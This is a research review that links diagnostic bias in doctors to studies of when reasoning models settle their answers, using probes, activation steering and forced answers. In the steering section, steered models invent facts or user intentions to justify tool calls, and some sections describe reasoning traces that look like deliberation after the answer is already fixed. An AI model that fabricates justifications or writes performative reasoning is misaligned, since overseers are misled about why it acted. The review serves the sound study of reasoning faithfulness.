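The researchers are cautious about this interpretation. Their instructions told students to hurry and that "the first impression is often correct", which may have encouraged premature closure. Confirmation bias could also shorten reading time, if students read the remaining findings only to check the diagnosis they already favored.

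Residents in two other experiments slowed down when a case was likely to mislead them. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) studied doctors' tendency to favor a diagnosis that comes easily to mind because they have just seen a similar case. Residents spent 79 seconds on cases that resembled a disease they had just seen, and 76 seconds on the same cases when they had not seen it. Mamede, Zandbergen and Carvalho Filho found that doctors took longer and were less confident when a case contained a salient distracting feature. Perhaps the residents knew enough to notice that something didn't fit, while many of the students did not. The different instructions could also explain why residents and students behaved differently. Either way, reading time is a poor guide to whether someone has settled on a diagnosis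 too early.

### Were the students biased at all?

In *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment, Norman (2026) questions whether it showed a bias. Students could not have known that the researchers regarded the old cancer as a distraction. To them it was one more finding, and they should assign a disease a higher probability when a finding makes it more likely.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, shows what he means. In its odds form,

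odds after a finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the finding is under one diagnosis than under the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lawyer's other findings favor cirrhosis over cancer by 8 to 1, and that his old cancer is four times as probable if he has cancer now. The odds fall to 2 to 1. A careful diagnostician would be less sure of cirrhosis but would still choose it. If the ratio were ten instead of four, cancer would be the better bet, and a student who chose it would have reasoned well and been wrong.

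The position of the finding doesn't affect this calculation, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. Norman accepts that his account predicts no gap between early and late features, and he considers the observed gap small. He has a point about accuracy, since the difference between 0.11 and 0.17 was not statistically significant. But his account doesn't explain why students read faster when the feature came first.

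Other evidence suggests that early information can have more influence than it deserves. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for anchoring bias during physician decision-making*, studied emergency patients with heart failure who were short of breath. When the first note on arrival mentioned heart failure, doctors were less likely, or slower, to test for a blood clot in the lung. Since every patient had heart failure, the mention should have told the doctors little. But the mentions were not random, and nurses may have included them more often when heart failure was the likelier cause of the breathlessness.

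Norman's objection means that a model's shift toward cancer after reading about the old operation does not prove anchoring. To test for anchoring, a researcher needs to present the same findings in different orders. If the final answer depends on the order, the model is giving some findings more or less weight than it should under Bayes' rule. Even then, a model that leans toward cancer halfway through the vignette may be responding sensibly to what it has read so far. It would be making an error if it kept that answer after reading the liver findings.

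### Faulty reasoning or missing knowledge?

Researchers also disagree about why doctors make these mistakes. Ginsburg takes a view common in medical teaching, that errors come mostly from faulty thinking rather than missing knowledge. *Clarifying the muddle*, a paper on classifying medical biases, finds that many position papers and expert guidelines also treat biases as a primary cause of medical error. If this is right, doctors already have the knowledge they need, and a procedure such as guided reflection should help them use it.

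Doctors can sometimes correct themselves without learning anything new, which supports this view. AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* describes an experiment in which Mamede and colleagues induced errors by showing residents similar cases, then had them reflect on their diagnoses. Average scores rose from 2.03 to 2.31 among first-year residents and from 1.55 to 2.03 among second-years. The residents must have had some relevant knowledge that they didn't use the first time.

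Al Essa and colleagues measured premature closure, but they regard it as a consequence of misplaced confidence in an early diagnosis. They think doctors are susceptible to it because they lack knowledge, especially of the findings that distinguish diseases that look alike. Norman agrees that premature closure describes how a wrong diagnosis comes about rather than what causes it.

The students' scores fit the knowledge explanation. Even without a distracting feature, their average accuracy was only 0.27, so many of them probably could not have diagnosed these cases under any conditions. Reflecting on cirrhosis won't help a student who doesn't know that it can cause spider-shaped blood vessels.

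Reviews of real diagnostic errors may undercount those caused by missing knowledge. One well-known review of 100 errors attributed only about 3 percent to this cause. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues argue that a reviewer can see what went wrong in a doctor's reasoning more easily than why. A doctor who doesn't know that a disease can present in an unusual way will appear to have forgotten to consider the disease.

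### Three ways to test the dispute

A trial in eight Brazilian hospitals is the best evidence for the knowledge explanation. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020), 91 residents did a two-hour exercise. They diagnosed written cases, listed the evidence for and against several look-alike diseases, and picked out the findings that told the diseases apart. Then they compared their lists with experts' lists. Half worked on diseases that cause jaundice and the other half on diseases that cause chronic diarrhea.

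A week later, to mislead the residents, the researchers had each of them judge a set of cases that included either viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhea. The residents then diagnosed new cases without being reminded to reflect. Some of these resembled the disease they had just seen but had a different cause. On those cases, residents who had studied the relevant group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1, compared with 0.24 for those who had studied the other group (95 percent confidence interval for the difference 0.05 to 0.27). They also gave the misleading diagnosis half as often.

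Both groups of residents had practiced the same procedure, and a general habit of reflection would have protected both, so the difference between them must come largely from what they had learned about particular diseases. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't rule out that the habit helped everyone a little. It also tested the residents only once, after a week, and on only two sets of diseases.

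The failure to teach reflection as a general skill fits this result. The residents whom Kuhn and colleagues trained could recite the procedure but later reasoned much like the control group. The same team had earlier tried using worked examples alone, which also failed. Yet in an experiment by Ibiapina and colleagues, students who practiced reflection became more accurate on similar cases a week later. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that this benefit may have come from learning about those diseases rather than from the procedure itself.

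In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) timed 117 residents and found that they spent an average of 129 seconds on cases they got wrong and 115 seconds on cases they got right. If hasty reasoning were the main cause of errors, the wrong diagnoses should usually have been the quicker ones. The comparison was within each resident, so the difference doesn't merely reflect better doctors working faster. But easy cases take less time and produce fewer errors, so slowing down could still help on a given case.

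The researchers had also tried to induce bias but failed. In an exploratory analysis, the few errors that matched the misleading disease took 115 seconds, as long as correct diagnoses, while other errors took 136 seconds. The difference between the two kinds of error could be due to chance. If it holds up, a quick diagnosis might come from either real recognition or a strong anchor.

### Reflection needs something to work with

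The two explanations can be reconciled, because reflection may help a doctor who has the relevant knowledge but hasn't used it, and do little for one who lacks it. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues tested 62 residents on the findings that distinguish the diseases in their experiment. The half with better knowledge gave the misleading diagnosis an average of 0.35 times in four cases, compared with 0.97 times for the other half. Both halves spent about 80 seconds on each of these cases, so extra thinking time doesn't explain the difference. But the study did not assign knowledge at random, and residents who knew more about these diseases may have been better diagnosticians in other ways.

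Patient Safety Solutions' *Diagnostic Error Salient Distracting Features* (2014) describes an experiment in which reflection on cases with distracting features led to more correct diagnoses, but not among students. The students' lack of knowledge is a plausible reason. It could also explain why students in the trials by Lambe and Kämmer so often listed the right diagnosis and then chose another, since it is much easier to know that cirrhosis is possible than to know which finding should decide the diagnosis. The final-year students who improved after reflecting on pictures of skin conditions may have known enough to benefit.

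A model may be a better subject than a student for separating knowledge from reasoning. In a fresh conversation, a researcher can ask it which findings distinguish cirrhosis from cancer that has spread to the liver, and can also give it the lawyer's case without the old operation. If it fails both tests, its failure on the misleading version is weak evidence of early commitment, because no instruction could make it recall what it never learned. If it passes both and still answers prostate cancer when the operation is mentioned, it has the knowledge but isn't using it, and a consider-the-alternative instruction has the best chance of working.

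The wording of the instruction matters for the same reason. "Consider other diagnoses" leaves the model to find both the alternative and the evidence. "What would explain the blood vessels on his chest?" points to the decisive finding, and "Could this be cirrhosis?" names the answer. A specific question might succeed where a general one fails, as the more specific checklists did with doctors, but whoever wrote the question would deserve part of the credit. In ordinary use, the prompt writer usually doesn't know which finding the model will overlook.

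Training a model to consider alternatives raises the problem that Kuhn and colleagues ran into. A model trained on misleading liver cases might do better on new liver cases because it has learned more about the liver. To show that it has learned to reconsider, the model would have to improve without a reminder in the prompt, on diseases or whole subjects that the training left out.

Researchers who study doctors also rarely know what a doctor thought before the misleading cue appeared. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* recommends varying whether doctors state a diagnosis before or after seeing the cue, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether it changed the doctors' first impression or how they treated later evidence. Stating a diagnosis could itself commit a doctor to it, but a researcher studying a model can avoid this problem by forcing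 an answer in one copy of the run and letting another continue undisturbed. The paper also suggests that long deliberation followed by an unchanged diagnosis may be an effort to justify the first impression.

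## Has a reasoning model already decided before it starts to reason?

On some tasks, a probe of a reasoning model's internal state can predict the model's final choice before it writes any reasoning. There is weaker evidence that this early state causes the choice. On tasks that take several steps, a probe often can't predict the answer until the model has worked through the steps in text.

### Predicting a tool call from the prompt

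Esakkiraja and colleagues studied the choice of whether to call a tool. A tool is an outside program, such as a weather service, that a model uses by writing a request in a fixed format. Each prompt contained a user's request and a list of available tools, which could be empty. One set of prompts came from When2Call, a benchmark in which a tool call is the right action about 57 percent of the time. In the other cases, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that the tools can't help. A second set, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixed simple requests that an available tool could handle with requests that none could.

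The main experiments used two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, with roughly 4 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers collected each model's activations at nine points, from the end of the prompt to the first token after the reasoning. At each point, and in layers spread through the network, they trained a separate probe to predict whether the model would call a tool:

p = σ(**w** · **x**), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

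Here **x** is the activation, **w** is a list of weights that training adjusts, and p is the predicted probability of a tool call. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a probe separates runs that ended in a tool call from runs that did not. It is the probability that the probe gives a random run of the first kind a higher score than a random run of the second, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the first reasoning token, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them.

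The early probe also predicted the same action as the probe at the end of the reasoning in over 80 percent of cases, and the late probe matched the models' actions almost perfectly. When the two probes disagreed, either the model changed its decision while reasoning or the early probe was wrong.

The probes did worse about 5 percent of the way into the trace, then recovered. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty as the model checks itself. Another possibility is that activations this early mostly carry information for writing the next word. Average trace lengths before steering ranged from about 160 to 1,060 tokens, so 5 percent is only about 10 to 50 tokens in, when a model is often still restating the request. The dip therefore doesn't show that the model's leaning had weakened, though forcing an answer at that point could test whether it had.

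### Steering the choice

To test whether the early state also helps cause the choice, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models. With **μ**₊ and **μ**₋ as the average activations at the end of the prompt in runs with and without a tool call, the steering vector was

**v** = **μ**₊ − **μ**₋.

They then replaced an activation **h** with

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**.

A positive α steers the model toward calling a tool, and a negative α steers it away. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the model's choice when the model reasoned before acting. Each figure is based on 100 test examples.

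| Model and benchmark | Tool call to no call | No call to tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The effect seems specific to the tool-call direction. To test whether any large disturbance would change the models' behavior, the researchers also steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated task (judging statements true or false). This reversed none of the choices.

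One user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it noted the same mismatch between the request and the tool, then reasoned that since the user wanted to play a song and the function set the volume, the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and it made that call. The trace contains a bad argument but no sign that the researchers had pushed the model toward its conclusion.

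Such arguments were common. Two other models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the traces with and without steering and sorted the differences into six categories. They agreed on the category for 58 of the When2Call examples in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, the steered model invented facts, settings or user intentions to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds.

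Steering away from a tool call more often produced hesitation. When asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model wrote nearly three times as much as before, expressed doubt about whether it also needed the state, and asked the user for more details. The task may partly explain this contrast, because a model can nearly always justify asking for more information but can hardly ever justify changing the volume when the user requests a song.

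### Is the early signal a decision?

The prompt may largely determine the right action. If the list of tools is empty, or contains only a volume control, a probe may detect that no tool fits rather than that the model has decided not to call one. The two will usually occur together in a model that is good at the task.

A model's activations can carry good information about whether it needs a tool without determining whether it calls one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had six models attempt each task without tools and labeled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. Probes at the end of the prompt predicted this label with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96, yet the models often called tools they didn't need. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could solve without tools.

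Esakkiraja and colleagues trained their probes on what the models did, which is better evidence of a decision. A stricter test would use only cases where the model chose the wrong action. If the early probe predicted those errors, it would be detecting more than which action is correct.

The steering results have a different weakness. The researchers computed the vector from activations at the end of the prompt, but they added it both while the model processed the prompt and throughout its response, including when it reasoned and chose an action. A reversal therefore shows only that the vector can influence the choice at some point. To isolate the early state, a researcher would have to change only the activations before the reasoning.

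A comparison within the same experiment suggests that the later pushes mattered. When Qwen3-4B responded without reasoning, the strongest steering produced a tool call in 29 percent of the When2Call examples that had none before steering, compared with 62 percent when the model reasoned first. If steering only changed a decision made before reasoning, it's not clear why reasoning would double its effect. It's more likely that the steered model wrote arguments for the call, which then influenced its choice.

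The steering was also very strong. By the published formula, α = 1 would move the average activation for cases without a tool call to the average for cases with a tool call. The strongest settings were α = 12 and, for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, α = 30. At the weakest setting on When2Call, steering reversed between 3 and 16 percent of choices when the models reasoned. These results show that steering can change the choice, but not that natural differences in the early state normally decide it.

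Both steered models are also small. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports that similar methods work on 12 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Adding the difference between two tools' average activations switched the model from one tool to the other in 77 to 100 percent of simple test prompts. But these models were instruction-tuned, which means they were trained to follow requests but not necessarily to reason at length first, and the choice was which tool to call rather than whether to call one.

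### Answers that come before the explanation

The same pattern appears with ordinary questions. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to spot anachronisms, judge whether an action was socially acceptable, judge whether a statement about sports was plausible, and decide whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Each prompt included four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers probed the activations at the final colon.

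The probes predicted the eventual answer almost perfectly for anachronisms and social judgments, with AUROCs of at least 0.988 in every model. AUROCs were 0.81 to 0.96 for sports questions and only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Reasoning generally helped most on deduction, where the probes predicted the answer least well. Writing out its reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 percent on deduction, but only from 87.4 to 87.8 percent on anachronisms.

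Cox and colleagues then steered the models toward the wrong answer. This steering should be compared with an equally large push in a random direction, because a model too disturbed to reason will guess, and guessing changes about half of all yes-or-no answers. Steering along the probe's direction was more effective than the random push, most clearly in the larger models. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an earlier version of the same work by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, reported that steering reversed over 50 percent of answers. The later version's abstract replaces this figure with "often."

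Some steered models generated a false premise that fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others generated true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow from them. For example, one wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on the stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. Steering may have changed the answer by changing the reasoning when the premise was false, but it seems to have affected the answer more directly when the premises were true.

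An earlier experiment that led to this work, on Gemma 2 9B alone, found the two kinds in similar numbers among 69 steered answers about sports. But in the larger study, Cox and colleagues had another model classify a sample of 200 steered answers, and it classified 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Many of the reversals may therefore come from damaged reasoning rather than a clean change of answer.

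Like Esakkiraja and colleagues, they steered the model throughout its response, including where it stated its answer. They acknowledge that some of the effect may come from biasing which words the model chose there. They describe the direction as available before the reasoning starts and relevant to the answer, but leave open whether steering changes an actual commitment.

They also tested whether the answer depended on the written reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning behind correct answers with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they inserted reasoning for the opposite conclusion, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. The models already had an answer before they reasoned, but opposing text could still change it.

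Cox and colleagues' one experiment on a reasoning model gave weaker results. In GPT-OSS-20B, early probes scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect on every task. They suggest that a reasoning model's answer depends more on what it writes, because its training rewards useful reasoning. But the method may also have been unsuited to this model. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of its network. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their own steering experiments because they thought this design called for a different technique, although their early probes predicted its tool calls well.

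### A decision that forms during the reasoning

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied another choice between acting and not acting and found the opposite pattern. Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was appropriate about 13 percent of the time, for example when the group had accepted a false claim.

A probe can score well from the wording of a prompt alone, so the researchers also trained a simple classifier on the words of the conversation, with no access to the model. They compared conversations of the same type so that a probe couldn't succeed just by telling the types apart. They chose the best layer without looking at the test data, since picking the layer that scores highest on the test makes a probe look better than it is.

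With these controls, there was little sign of an early decision. Before the reasoning began, the probe had an AUROC of 0.664, against 0.631 for the classifier that saw only the words, a difference well within the variation between test splits. The probes still scored only 0.64 to 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the trace, but 0.976 at the end.

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because by then the model may already have written what it will do, and a probe can pick that up from the text. The low scores before that point are more informative, because if the model had decided at the start whether to speak or stay silent, a probe should have detected it, as it could for tool calls.

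Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to give its decision immediately. In this version, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the words alone. A high score is expected because the next token is the decision, but the result shows that the same base model can learn to decide before writing anything.

Before the reasoning, a probe could tell which of five kinds of help the conversation called for, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept, with 51 percent accuracy. After the reasoning, its accuracy was 34 percent. Chance would be 20 percent, although probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 29. So the model seems to have recognized the kind of situation before it decided how to respond.

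The model's behavior without reasoning supports this account. With reasoning turned off, the original model spoke up in 98.9 percent of the cases where it should have stayed silent. With reasoning on, it did so in only 23.2 percent, but the share of good opportunities to speak that it missed rose from 2.6 to 57.9 percent. If its readiness to speak counts as an early answer, that answer was nearly the same for every conversation, and reasoning changed it in most of them, sometimes wrongly.

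Turning reasoning off also changes the format of the response, which may itself affect the decision. Mendi and Bent found that cutting off the second half of a trace changed many decisions, but replacing that half with neutral filler of the same length changed even more of them. They could show that the content mattered only by comparing traces that kept their first half with traces made entirely of filler, and the content's effect was modest.

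These results come from a small set of shortened conversations, with 196 in the test that followed the decision through the trace. On full conversations, the early probe did somewhat better than a simple text classifier, though still much worse than the late probe. The same comparison would help in the tool-call study. If a classifier given only the words of the prompt could predict tool calls with an AUROC near 0.90, we could learn little from the early probes about when the model decides.

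### Easy steps first, harder steps in the text

With arithmetic problems, researchers can separate the parts a model solves early from the parts it solves later. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4; A = ?" in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*. Finding B takes one step and finding A takes two. The models saw worked examples and wrote out their steps before answering.

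In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe could read B's value from the prompt with 99.7 percent accuracy but A's with only 54.7 percent. A's value became fully readable only as the model wrote its steps. On three-step problems, the probe's accuracy for the final answer before the model wrote any steps fell to 25 percent. Larger models and models from other families showed broadly the same pattern.

The model worked out some early results that it did not need. When a problem included an equation irrelevant to the answer, a probe could also read that equation's solution from the prompt with 99 percent accuracy.

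Kudo and colleagues then ran a causal test that avoids the main weakness of the steering experiments. They copied the activations for B from a problem with "B = 2 + 3" into a run with "B = 2 + 4", changing only the prompt's activations. The model then wrote its steps as though B were 5 and answered 6 instead of 7, in all 2,000 test problems. Changing activations slightly later in the prompt had no effect.

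Next, they repeated the swap but made the model continue from written steps in which B was 6, and it answered 7 every time. The early value had affected the answer only through what the model wrote, and different text overrode it. The problems were short and artificial, and the causal tests used one model that was not a reasoning model, so the result may not carry over to longer reasoning or to questions of judgment.

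### Which tasks show early decisions?

Early answers are most common when the model can get from prompt to answer in one step, as in spotting an iPhone in a story about the Second World War or seeing that no available tool plays music. A model has only a fixed number of layers before it writes its first token. If a problem needs a chain of results, each depending on the last, the model can store them in the text as it goes. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gives an example from a multi-step task. The model was right 1.5 percent of the time when asked for the answer straight after the question. Its accuracy rose to 27 percent after three written steps and reached 56 percent only after the full chain.

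Early answers occur on open-ended questions as well as yes-or-no ones. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained to predict real events from news articles. On 67 percent of the questions in their main test, the answer the model gave when forced to respond before any reasoning matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. Because the questions were open-ended, few of these matches can be due to chance.

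Reasoning raised the forecaster's accuracy by only 1.9 points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4 percent of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72 percent of the time. Sarfati and colleagues attribute most of these errors to missing knowledge, because the right answer was usually not among the candidates the model rated as likely at the start. More reasoning couldn't supply that knowledge, just as more thought couldn't supply it for students who didn't know the signs of cirrhosis.

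The number of steps doesn't explain everything, though. Deciding whether to join a conversation doesn't obviously take many steps, yet *Why2Speak* found almost no early decision. Perhaps the prompt left more room for judgment about when interrupting is worthwhile, whereas a list of tools often determines whether a call makes sense.

The lawyer's diagnosis combines both kinds of task. A model could get from his old operation to recurrent cancer in one step, but it has to combine several findings to reach cirrhosis. A probe might therefore find an early leaning toward cancer, although none of these experiments used misleading medical cases. The results on anachronisms and arithmetic suggest that later text could still overturn such a leaning. An instruction to consider alternatives might then work without changing the early state, if it gets the model to write about the evidence for cirrhosis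 and not just mention the disease.

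## When does the answer become fixed during the reasoning?

On factual multiple-choice questions, large reasoning models often have a stable answer near the start of the trace. On problems that need several steps, the answer usually settles later, often in one sudden step, and the model keeps writing afterward. These timings are approximate because each method of measuring them can miss a commitment or detect one that isn't there.

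### Two ways to date a commitment

The simplest method is to make the model answer before it finishes reasoning. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence. A trace of *n* sentences gives the forced answers *A*₀, *A*₁, ..., *A*ₙ, where *A*₀ comes before any reasoning. They dated the decision to the last switch, the last point where a forced answer differs from the one before it. If the forced answer in the lawyer's case were prostate cancer after each of the first nine sentences and cirrhosis from the tenth on, the last switch would come at the tenth sentence.

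Forced answers usually record only the model's top choice. If the model's confidence in a diagnosis of prostate cancer fell from 90 to 55 percent, the forced answer would stay the same, even though a little more evidence might now change it. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase used to force an answer also pushes the model to settle on one when it might otherwise have kept deliberating.

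Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, show how much forcing an answer can matter. They gave Qwen3-32B the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... + 99 − 100, which equals −50. When forced to answer a tenth of the way through the trace, the model gave 50. When they let it continue freely from the same point, all eight continuations reached −50. Across 500 mathematics problems, forced answers at this point were right 34 percent of the time, but on 70 percent of the problems at least six of the eight free continuations were right. Rewording the request for an answer did not close the gap.

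A probe doesn't interrupt the model, but the activations it reads carry much more than the answer, which makes the answer harder to isolate. Boppana and colleagues found that probes on a single token were right at most 32 percent of the time on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25 percent. Attention probes, which combine the activations of all the tokens so far using learned weights, worked better. On easier questions, the best one predicted the model's final choice 88 percent of the time, averaged over the whole trace.

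### Recall questions and multi-step questions

Boppana and colleagues used both methods on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). As a third measure, they had another language model, the monitor, read the unfinished trace and name the answer it pointed to, or give none if it didn't yet point to one. If the probe can predict the answer but the monitor can't, the activations contain information about the answer that isn't yet evident in the trace.

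The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that cover 57 subjects and mostly require recall. On these, probes and forced answers were often correct from the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On the harder questions, which came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

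Boppana and colleagues summarized the contrast between the probe and the monitor as the difference in how fast their accuracy rose along the trace. A value near zero means that both rose at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its activations on hard questions too.

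On a recall question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe on DeepSeek-R1 showed over 90 percent confidence before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about what a line of code would print in Python 3, the probe reached 90 percent confidence in an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. The answer can therefore still change after the probe shows high confidence halfway through a trace.

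Difficulty also depends on the model. In the smallest model of the DeepSeek-R1 family, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy on the same recall questions started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace.

Readers often take a "wait" or a change of direction in a trace as a sign of real reconsideration. To test this, Boppana and colleagues compared the 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces in which the probe stayed above 90 percent confidence throughout with the other traces. The confident traces contained 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realizations or backtracks per step, and the others contained 0.045. These rates suggest only that such moments are about half as common when the model is confident throughout. The claim in the paper's abstract is stronger, that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe.

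The timing of these reconsiderations was even less informative. In DeepSeek-R1, they often followed a shift in the probe on recall questions but not on science questions. In GPT-OSS, they tended to come before the shift, and the patterns changed with the window size. An instruction to consider alternatives would probably weaken the signal further, because the model might write "wait, could this be cirrhosis?" only to comply with the prompt.

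### A sudden step to a stable answer

Scalena and colleagues looked for the sentence that settles the answer. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence *i*. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence,

*i*\* = the *i* that maximizes *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁.

The size of the largest rise in confidence is evidence that commitment is sudden. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and confidence was mostly near either its starting level or its final level. Defining commitment by the largest rise doesn't by itself show that it is sudden, because every trace has a largest rise.

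The boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the trace in gemma-4-26B, depending on the problem set, and after 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family affects the timing more than task difficulty does, which seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues. But Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which the model was wrong without reasoning and became much more confident with it. This removed questions that a model can answer at once, where commitment comes earliest.

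When gpt-oss-20b solved the same mathematics problem twice, the two traces contained largely the same temporary guesses before the boundary, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. If this carries over to diagnosis, a misleading case might produce the same wrong temporary guess across repeated runs.

Datta and colleagues found that commitment depends heavily on the task. They ignored brief flips, in which the forced answer changed for a few sentences and then changed back. With those excluded, Qwen3-4B's answer stayed the same throughout in 99 percent of cases where the model had to pick a tool, 67 percent of multiple-choice questions and 63 percent of search queries, but only 24 percent of mathematics problems. Across all tasks, the answer switched in 32 percent of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last switch.

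However, some text will nearly always follow the last switch. If an answer switched once at a random point, half the trace would come after the switch on average. Datta and colleagues found that 32 to 67 percent of tokens came after the last switch on harder benchmarks, which is not clearly more than half. The large share of answers that never switched is better evidence of early commitment. It's also unclear whether the brief flips are noise, as Datta and colleagues think, or whether the model sometimes briefly adopts an alternative.

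*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* used a different measure of commitment and also found that text and activations often disagreed in nine models. In 58 percent of the steps where they disagreed, the internal answer had already stabilized, but the text still read as if the model were deliberating.

Even when a model commits early on many questions, the rest of its reasoning can still raise average accuracy. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, forced five open models to answer at every tenth of the trace. Accuracy rose by 18 to 33 points from start to finish, most steeply in the last 40 percent. Random tokens of the same length changed accuracy by −4 to +4 points, and reasoning about a different question mostly lowered it. The gain therefore came from the trace's question-specific content rather than its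 length. Part of the late rise may occur because some traces state their answer near the end, and the model can copy it when forced to answer.

### Is a recoverable answer already decided?

Wang and Zhu report that, across mathematics, science and programming problems in five model set-ups, 52 to 88 percent of tokens come after the answer is "recoverable". An answer becomes recoverable at the first point from which at least three-quarters of the free continuations reach it (or seven-eighths, for models with their reasoning mode turned off). Readers could easily take the figure as a measure of wasted text.

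The continuations still had to do most of the remaining reasoning. Those that started a tenth of the way into a mathematics trace averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 left in the original. A majority vote over eight attempts started from scratch was right on 87.6 percent of solvable problems, almost as many as the 89.0 percent for continuations from the first tenth of a trace. Replacing 30 percent of that first tenth with random tokens lowered the continuations' success by less than 3 points.

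On these problems, the measure mostly shows that the model was going to find the answer, not that it had already found it. The early text contributed more on the science questions, where eight fresh attempts scored 14 to 20 points lower than Wang and Zhu's method of continuing from partial traces.

### A wrong start tends to last

In the lawyer's case, the worry is that the early answer is wrong. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, sampled 64 traces for each of 60 competition mathematics problems. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step and made the model answer at that point. In a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, final accuracy was 40 percent lower on average when this first answer was wrong. The link between wrong first answers and wrong final answers also held among problems of similar difficulty, although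 hard problems, which produce wrong answers at both points, could explain part of it.

Liao and colleagues tested whether an early error causes a late one. They took the closing summary of a correct solution, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it remained in the working. Then they placed this text at the start of a new trace. Accuracy was 28.5 percent with the altered number and 94.8 percent with the correct one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 37.0 and 71.4 percent.

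A nearly complete solution with one wrong number is unusually likely to mislead a model. When given ordinary wrong first steps on 53 problems, most models scored between 3.7 and 11.4 points lower than when they started fresh, and the largest, Qwen3-235B, scored no lower. Liao and colleagues chose these first steps because two smaller models failed to recover from them, so the modest losses are fairly encouraging.

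In the experiment with planted errors, the researchers added the word "Alternatively" after the first step, which is about the shortest possible prompt to consider an alternative. The models still reached a wrong answer most of the time. Qwen3-8B also went wrong in more than a quarter of the runs that began with correct working. The experiment had no version without the word, so it can't show whether "Alternatively" corrected some errors, caused some or made no difference.

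### Is the probe reading the answer or the next word?

When a model compares several candidate diagnoses in its reasoning trace, it has to name them. Just before it writes "cirrhosis", its activations must contain the information needed to produce that word, even if its final diagnosis will be prostate cancer. A probe that detects cirrhosis at this point may be detecting the next word rather than a decision.

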